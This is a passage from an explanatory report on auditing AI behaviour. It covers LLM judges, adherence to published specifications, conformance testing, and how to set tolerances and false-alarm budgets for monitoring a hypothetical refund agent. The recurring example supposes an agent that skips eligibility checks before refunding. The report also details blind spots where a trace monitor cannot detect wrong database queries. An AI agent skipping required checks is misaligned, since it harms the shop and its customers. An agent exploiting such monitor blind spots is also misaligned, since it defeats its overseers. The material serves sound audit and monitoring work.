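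Using judges from other companies helps show whether self-judging inflates scores. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average verdict of three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores were not very different, so there is little sign that self-judging inflated the results much. All three judges could still make the same mistake, for example if they were trained on similar text.

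Rhodes and Singer never used the same model as both judge and candidate. When they rescored the same replies with two more judges from different companies, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22. A statement such as "this model follows 80% of the rules" therefore means little without the name of the judge.

Safety rankings can also change with the evaluator. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that three commercial systems were safer than every open model under two evaluators. Under the judge supplied with the SORRY-Bench benchmark, however, a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fulfilled 13.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 17.0% to 23.2% for the three commercial systems.

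Repeating the judgment removes some randomness but not a consistent error. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judges evaluate the output of two simulated human-resources applications many times. Their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but their reasons were much less stable. In the worst case, only about 19% of the explanations for a word-limit rule agreed, because the judges reported different word counts. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check exactly, and language models only for questions of meaning.

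A judge's errors can also hide real differences between models. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of compliant replies and accepts 30% of violations. A model that complies 90% of the time would score 88.5%, and one that complies 80% of the time would score 82%. The measured gap would be 6.5 points instead of 10. To estimate these error rates, an auditor needs people to label a sample of the replies. OpenAI did something similar for its rubrics, using hypothetical replies that people had labeled as compliant or not.

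### Rules that conflict or leave cases open

Another objection is that a written specification often doesn't determine the right answer. Under one statement in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should help prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and acknowledge its lack of expertise. In SpecEval, the judges marked several models as noncompliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording and missed its purpose. The low scores on this statement therefore reflect the wording and the judges more than the models' behavior.

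The Model Spec settles some conflicts in advance by ranking instructions by authority, with the developer of an application above its user. In one of Guo and Wolfe's tests, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so the compliant reply is one haiku.

More detailed rules can settle other cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes documents written to resolve borderline cases, including one of more than 300 lines on harassment alone. But these documents only cover how to classify content, a narrower task than describing how an assistant should behave in every situation.

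OpenAI's rubrics resolve individual cases, and OpenAI can say which interpretation of the Model Spec it intended because it wrote the document. An outside auditor who writes a rubric is partly guessing, so a low score may mean only that the auditor and the developer read a sentence differently. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) instead compares models' behavior with the safety policies the models themselves state. This avoids disputes about a company's document, but a model can follow its stated policy perfectly even if that policy is bad.

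Some rules are also left out of audits. Rhodes and Singer extracted 572 rules from the two AI companies' documents and judged 68% of them testable in a single reply or tool call. They removed another 87 because testing them would have meant requesting prohibited content. That left about 300 rules, and the omitted rules included some of the most safety-critical.

### Whether the prompts represent real use

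None of these specification audits draws its prompts from a random sample of real conversations. The mix of prompts can change the overall score even if the model behaves the same way in each situation. Suppose a model follows its specification on 95% of routine requests and 70% of medical ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a compliance rate of 82.5%. If 1% of real requests are medical and the rest are routine, the rate in real use is 94.75%. The higher figure describes average use better, but it barely reflects the failures that could do the most harm.

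Auditors can report a separate score for each type of request and let readers apply their own weights. A company could estimate the weights from its usage logs, though it would have to protect users' privacy. Outside auditors rarely have such logs. Auditors still need extra test prompts for rare situations. If 1% of conversations contain a medical request, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten.

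Audits against a trusted copy have an advantage here because a company can send its own customers' requests to both the deployed model and the copy, then compare the replies.

### What each audit can establish

| | Trusted copy | Published specification |
|---|---|---|
| A failure is evidence that | The service differs from the copy under the tested settings | The judge considers some replies contrary to the document |
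| Possible innocent explanations | A different template, system prompt, temperature or numerical precision | Ambiguous rules, a mistaken judge or an unrealistic prompt |
| A pass leaves open | Small or occasional substitutions, and faults that the copy shares | Untested situations, and violations that the judge missed |
| Main choice behind the result | Which configurations count as honest | How to interpret the rules and weight the prompts |

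A company that rents a model from a third party may need both kinds of audit. A developer's adherence score applies to the model the developer tested, and a provider that quantizes the model or changes its system prompt may serve a model that behaves differently. A test against a trusted copy can show whether the published score is likely to apply to the provider's version.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes this kind of behavioral evidence from process evidence, which is about how a developer trains and checks its models. Process evidence could show, for example, whether a company tested a new model against its specification before release, which nobody can learn from the model's replies.

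Most of these audits also examine only text. OpenAI's 596 prompts do not yet cover agentic tasks, though the company tests those separately. A refund agent could skip eligibility checks even if its model matched the trusted copy exactly and scored high on adherence to the specification, and neither kind of audit would reveal it.

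## Evidence on where to set the tolerance

The tolerance is the largest measured divergence that an auditor accepts as conforming. Earlier calculations put the refund agent at a trace distance of 0.12 from its reference, but an auditor needs a tolerance to judge whether 0.12 is acceptable. An auditor can justify a tolerance in four ways: by deriving it from a property the system must keep, by measuring how much the reference itself varies, by deciding how many false alarms to accept, or by requiring evidence that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. An auditor can reach different verdicts on the same log depending on the method.

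### Working back from a property that must survive

Engineers who design engines often analyze a simple model and then build something more complicated, so they need to know which conclusions about the model still hold for the product. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014), a collaboration with Toyota engineers, uses (τ, ε)-closeness. Two recorded signals are (τ, ε)-close if every point on each signal has a matching point on the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, matching points must also come after the same number of switches.

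The measure needs allowances for both time and value because real hardware has clock drift as well as small errors in value. If a valve opens five milliseconds late, a comparison of values alone would show the full difference between open and closed for those five milliseconds.

A required property can determine both ε and τ. Suppose a boiler must stay below 10 bar and its model never exceeds 8. Any boiler that is close to the model with ε = 2 stays below 10. If an alarm must sound within five seconds and the model's alarm sounds within four, τ can be one second. Gazda and Mousavi (2020), in *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance*, describe this as relaxing a formula. If the model satisfies "x > α", a close implementation satisfies "x > α − ε". *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (2014) gives rules for relaxing whole temporal formulas. Gazda and Mousavi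 proved that such rules are too loose to guarantee the reverse, because some implementations satisfy every relaxed formula without being close to the model.

Abbas and colleagues explain why engineers don't just check the property on the finished product. Engineers may know too little about a purchased component to check it formally, some requirements exist only in plain language, and much of a complex system's behavior has no specification. Checking that the system stays close to a trusted model covers some of this unspecified behavior.

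One of their experiments used a controller that keeps an engine's ratio of air to fuel near its ideal value. The implementation contained lookup tables, which the model replaced with polynomials. With τ fixed at 0.01, the software searched for inputs that drove the two outputs apart and found that the smallest workable ε was about 0.718. This figure measures the distance between the outputs but doesn't justify using that distance as the tolerance. The designer judged the output error against the error of the polynomials, which was at most 0.41, and hoped the two would be of the same order of magnitude.

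Another experiment suggests that one tolerance may not suit every part of a system. Abbas and colleagues altered the boundaries at which a simulated navigation system switches modes, and required the altered version to return to the original's mode within half a second. Changes to the horizontal boundaries never broke this requirement in 20 runs of 500 tests each, but changes to the vertical boundaries broke it on the first test every time.

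### Systems that behave randomly

Two runs of a random system can differ even when the input is the same. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore require the distance between two systems' outputs to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose one system meets a requirement with a margin of c in all but a share δ₁ of its runs. They prove that the other system meets it with a margin of at least

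c − H · ε^γ

in all but a share δ + δ₁ of its runs. H and γ describe how quickly the margin can shrink as the outputs move apart, and both are 1 for the usual temporal-logic margins. The proof adds the probabilities of the two ways to fail: the first system misses its margin, or the outputs are too far apart.

An engineer can use this result to choose the tolerance. If the model has a two-bar safety margin in 98% of runs and the boiler must be safe in 95%, then ε can be two bar and δ can be 3%.

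To estimate ε, Qin and colleagues run both systems k times, sort the k distances between paired runs from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 pairs of runs and δ = 0.05, ε is the 49th distance. For a simulated car, 50 pairs gave an ε of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71.

In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) compare probabilities instead of individual runs. Two systems conform if their probabilities of satisfying each formula in a chosen family differ by less than a threshold c. They tested a detailed and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain, using one formula for each time t, which states that the air-to-fuel ratio reaches its working range by t. For each model, the probabilities of satisfying these formulas form the cumulative distribution of the time taken to reach that range, and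 the test measures the largest gap between the two distributions.

The models failed to conform at every setting, with c between 0.05 and 0.40 and confidence levels of 95% and 99%. The tests needed only 8 to 39 samples because the measured gap was 1.00, the maximum. The result casts doubt on the simplified model but gives little guidance on choosing c, since the models would have failed at any c below 1.

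Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a formula equally often and still behave completely differently. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong 60% of customers has the same refund rate as one that refunds the right 60%.

### Two limits for the refund agent

An unchecked refund either happens or doesn't, so there is no safety margin. The reference gives it a probability of zero, but a tolerance of 0.05 on the trace distance would allow it in up to 5% of runs. A shop that can't accept unchecked refunds should set the limit on them at zero.

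The limit on the refund share can be looser. Suppose each refund costs $50 and the shop has budgeted $32,500 per 1,000 requests. It can afford 650 refunds, so the limit is 65%, five percentage points above the reference. For errors that can occur at every step, the k-step bound similarly converts an acceptable failure rate into a tolerance per step.

### Measuring the reference's own variation

If nobody knows how far a system can diverge from its reference before losing a property, an auditor can ask whether the system differs from the reference more than the reference differs from itself. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, designed such a test for software that replaces parts of an agent's reasoning with faster scripts. They work at Pheo, which develops such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

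Each new script must match the traces of the agent it would replace. The test divides events into two groups:

- **Consequential actions** and the results of safety checks must match exactly.
- **Procedural steps** may vary. The software replays the reference several times and measures the edit distances between its runs. The script passes if its own distances from the reference don't tend to be larger.

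The second comparison uses a permutation test. Suppose three replays of the reference have distances of 0, 1 and 1, and three runs of the script have distances of 2, 3 and 3. If the labels made no difference, any three of the six distances would be equally likely to belong to the script. There are 20 ways to choose three, and only one gives a total as high as 8, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 20.

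The tolerance becomes wide when the reference is erratic. Weber and Taneja asked four language models the same 42 database questions three times each, and each model gave three identical answers to only 11 to 26 of them. Some of these differences may be harmless, but a faulty script could pass when the reference's traces vary this much. Where the variation is too wide, Weber and Taneja call the task "trace-opaque" and declare the test inapplicable instead of letting every script pass. They also withhold about a quarter of the test traces from the software that writes the scripts, so that it can't tailor scripts to them.

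For the refund agent, the outcome depends on which events count as consequential. If only R and D count, LRN and LCRN both reduce to R and match exactly. The missing check is then only a procedural difference of one event, which the looser test might accept. The auditor should therefore list C as consequential too.

### Failures that no threshold can catch

Weber and Taneja also examined errors by the guard, a small language model that decides whether a script can handle a question and fills in the details. The guard accepted 39 of 40 reworded questions and got one of those 39 wrong (2.6%). The question was how many support tickets in the "product" category were resolved. The guard filled in "product-category" instead, and the query returned 0 when the answer was 19.

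They then wrote 80 harder questions, designed to be near the limits of what the scripts could handle. The guard accepted 50 and got 13 of those wrong (26%). They checked each failure against the definition of the trace test and concluded that the test could not detect 11 of the 13 at any threshold.

Two things kept the check from detecting a database query for the wrong category. Reading a database is not a consequential action, so the exact match did not apply. The event labels also recorded the types of a call's arguments but not their values, so the wrong query produced the same trace as the right one. The measured distance was therefore zero, which even a tolerance of zero would accept.

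The 26% figure comes from deliberately difficult questions, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate in normal use. The explanation for the invisible failures is stronger evidence because it follows from how the test works. Weber and Taneja suggest including simple facts about the arguments in the labels. For example, a refund label could record whether the refund exceeded the order price.

### Setting a false-alarm budget

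An organization that monitors agents continuously may base its tolerance on the number of alarms its staff can investigate. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose this for agents in financial institutions. Their software converts each agent's written reasoning into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). It then measures the angle between the average vector from approved runs and the average vector from the latest 100 runs.

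To set the threshold, the software repeatedly draws two random samples from the approved runs and records how far apart their averages are. Any difference must be due to chance. If the budget is 5%, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these differences exceed. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest budgets of 5%, 1% and 10% for agents with high, medium and low risk.

Crossing the threshold δ has one of two consequences:

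| Measured drift | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to δ | None |
| Between δ and 1.5δ | A person reviews some runs while the agent keeps working |
| Above 1.5δ, or a review that stays open too long | The agent goes offline until it passes validation again |

A single threshold would determine both when to review a case and when to shut the agent down. The two-stage rule reserves shutdown, which is disruptive, for larger or persistent drift.

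The random samples must be the same size as the real ones. For high-risk agents, the approved average came from 500 runs and the recent average from 100, so the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut splits the 500 approved runs into two halves and compares them, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. Real comparisons are noisier than these split-half comparisons, so the shortcut sets the threshold too low. In the simulation, about 90% of comparisons for unchanged high-risk agents exceeded the threshold, instead of the intended 5%.

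With matching sample sizes, the monitor raised no alarms for ten unchanged agents and put all seven altered agents in the most serious category. But the data were artificial, and the alterations were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The experiment is good evidence that mismatched sample sizes cause false alarms, but weak evidence that the monitor would detect subtle drift.

A false-alarm budget also doesn't determine how large a change the monitor will notice. The table shows how often an alarm with a budget of about 5% would go off for the refund share:

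| True refund share | 100 runs (alarm at 69 refunds) | 1,000 runs (alarm at 626) | 10,000 runs (alarm at 6,081) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 61% | 6% | 16% | 66% |
| 65% | 23% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 72% | 78% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With 100 runs, the alarm usually fails to go off for an agent at the 65% limit, but with 10,000 runs it usually goes off for an agent at 61%, a level the shop can easily tolerate.

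### Testing for equivalence within a margin

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two systems are the same. If the result isn't significant, the systems may be the same, or the sample may be too small to show a difference. Suppose the refund agent pays 14 of 20 customers, or 70%. This doesn't differ significantly from 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the agent could be far outside the shop's limit.

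Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests, works as follows for a margin of five points:

1. Test whether the data rule out a refund share of 55% or less.
2. Test whether the data rule out a refund share of 65% or more.
3. Conclude that the share is within the margin only if both tests succeed.

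With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to fall between 55% and 65%.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used this method to see whether training language models on mathematics or coding changed other behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. They compared four small models before and after training, with a margin of five percentage points on every measure:

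| Training method | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example solutions | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 3 | 10 |

For each method, ten of the 60 comparisons were indeterminate, meaning that the data showed neither a shift nor equivalence. Listing only the shifts would have made these ten look like evidence of no change. When Elcock and colleagues divided the results for two of the models into 112 narrower comparisons, 47 were indeterminate for training on example solutions.

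Equivalence tests need many runs. With 100 runs, the 90% interval for the refund share extends about eight points in each direction, so even 60 refunds wouldn't show that the share is within five points of 60%. An agent whose true share is 60% needs about 1,040 runs for a 90% chance of passing. The test of Wang, Zarei and colleagues can also give positive evidence of conformance, but their formula requires about 1,500 runs of each system at c = 0.05 and 95% confidence, even if the measured gap is zero.

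The margin still needs a justification. Weber and Taneja used a margin of five points in a one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether a script is worse than the agent it replaces. They point out that a script with the 2.6% error rate they measured would pass easily. A five-point margin on unchecked refunds would also accept an agent that skips the check in 2% or 3% of runs.

### Four verdicts on one refund log

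The refund log covers 100 runs and contains 72 refunds, eight of them unchecked. Suppose the shop measures the reference's own variation by running a trusted agent several times on the same 100 orders, and the agent refunds between 63 and 65 of them each time.

| Basis for the tolerance | Eight unchecked refunds | 72 refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Property that must survive | Violation, because the limit is zero | Above the 65% limit, but possibly by chance |
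| Reference's own variation | Violation, because consequential steps must match | Outside the reference's range of 63 to 65 |
| False-alarm budget | Agent goes offline | Human review |
| Equivalence within five points | Not applicable, because there is no margin | Indeterminate |

All the methods that apply to unchecked refunds give the same answer, but the refund share is less clear. An agent with a true share of 65% would pay 72 or more customers in about 9% of samples, so the log isn't proof that this agent is over the limit. The budget method sets δ at nine points because the alarm goes off at 69 refunds. A 12-point excess is between δ and 1.5δ, which calls for a review.

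Running the trusted agent on the same orders gives the clearest result because it removes the variation between customers. But as with any trusted copy, the agent's own faults become part of the standard, and Weber and Taneja acknowledge that nobody audited the baseline in their method.

Even when the limit is zero, 3,000 refunds without a violation don't prove that the true rate is zero. By the rule of three, it could still be about 0.1%. Labeling errors can cause false alarms. If the abstraction function misses a real check in 0.1% of refunds, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day would get about ten false reports a day. Someone should verify each report, but the shop doesn't need to raise the limit.

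### Repeated tests

A shop that tests its agent every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent never changes. Lowering the weekly rate to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%. But with 1,000 runs a week, the chance of detecting a rise to 65% in any one week falls from 95% to about 57%.

The effect of correcting for multiple tests depends on what counts as passing. Elcock and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. In an equivalence test, this makes it harder to declare two systems equivalent by mistake. Weber and Taneja control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. In their trace test, a script passes unless the test rejects it, so this correction reduces mistaken rejections of good scripts but also makes it easier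 for bad ones to pass.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they look conclusive also increases errors. The confidence formula in the powertrain study assumes a fixed number of samples, but the software recalculates the confidence after each batch and stops once it is high enough. The true error rate can therefore be higher than stated. This is unlikely to affect the powertrain verdict, because the two models' samples didn't overlap.

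The auditor should keep comparing the agent with the original reference, not with last month's version, because small changes can add up. Two updates that each raise the refund share by four points would both pass a five-point test against the previous version, yet leave the agent eight points from where it started. Recalculating the tolerance from recent runs causes the same problem, because the threshold gradually comes to allow the agent's faults.

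A change in the agent's surroundings can also invalidate an old result. Weber and Taneja varied the number of scripts that their guard could choose from. The guard accepted questions that no script could answer only when there were at least 20 scripts and a similar-looking script was among them. It did so 18.8% of the time when both conditions held, and never in 220 attempts when only one did. A script that passed its tests alone may therefore need retesting when the developer adds a similar one.

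Most of these calculations assume that runs are independent. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that real runs may be correlated over time, which would make their threshold too low. A holiday sale, for example, could bring a week of unusual refund requests and set off an alarm even though the agent hadn't changed.

### The cost of each kind of error

A strict threshold causes more false alarms, and a loose one misses more real changes. If the shop can estimate what each error costs, it can choose the threshold with the lowest expected total. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a week, and there is a 2% chance in any week that the true refund share has risen to 65%. Missing this costs 50 extra refunds, or $2,500. The table compares a review that costs $200 with a shutdown that costs $5,000:

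| Alarm at | False alarms | Missed changes | Expected weekly cost, review | Expected weekly cost, shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 616 refunds | 16% | 1% | $32 | $780 |
| 626 refunds | 5% | 5% | $12 | $250 |
| 632 refunds | 2% | 11% | $10 | $110 |
| 640 refunds | 0.5% | 24% | $13 | $39 |

Of these thresholds, 632 has the lowest cost for a review and 640 has the lowest cost for a shutdown. This supports Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-stage rule, although they chose a fixed factor of 1.5 rather than deriving it from a cost calculation like this one.

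A test that is too strict can also cause less obvious problems. In another of Weber and Taneja's experiments, a system was supposed to learn, from its mistakes, when to look up information. Its early versions were slightly worse than the existing system, so the test rejected every update. The system never learned anything, and its flat results made it look as if the learning method had failed.

The shop may be unable to estimate the cost of failing to detect an unchecked refund, especially if the law requires the check. Investigating a report costs little by comparison, so the shop can afford to investigate every one.
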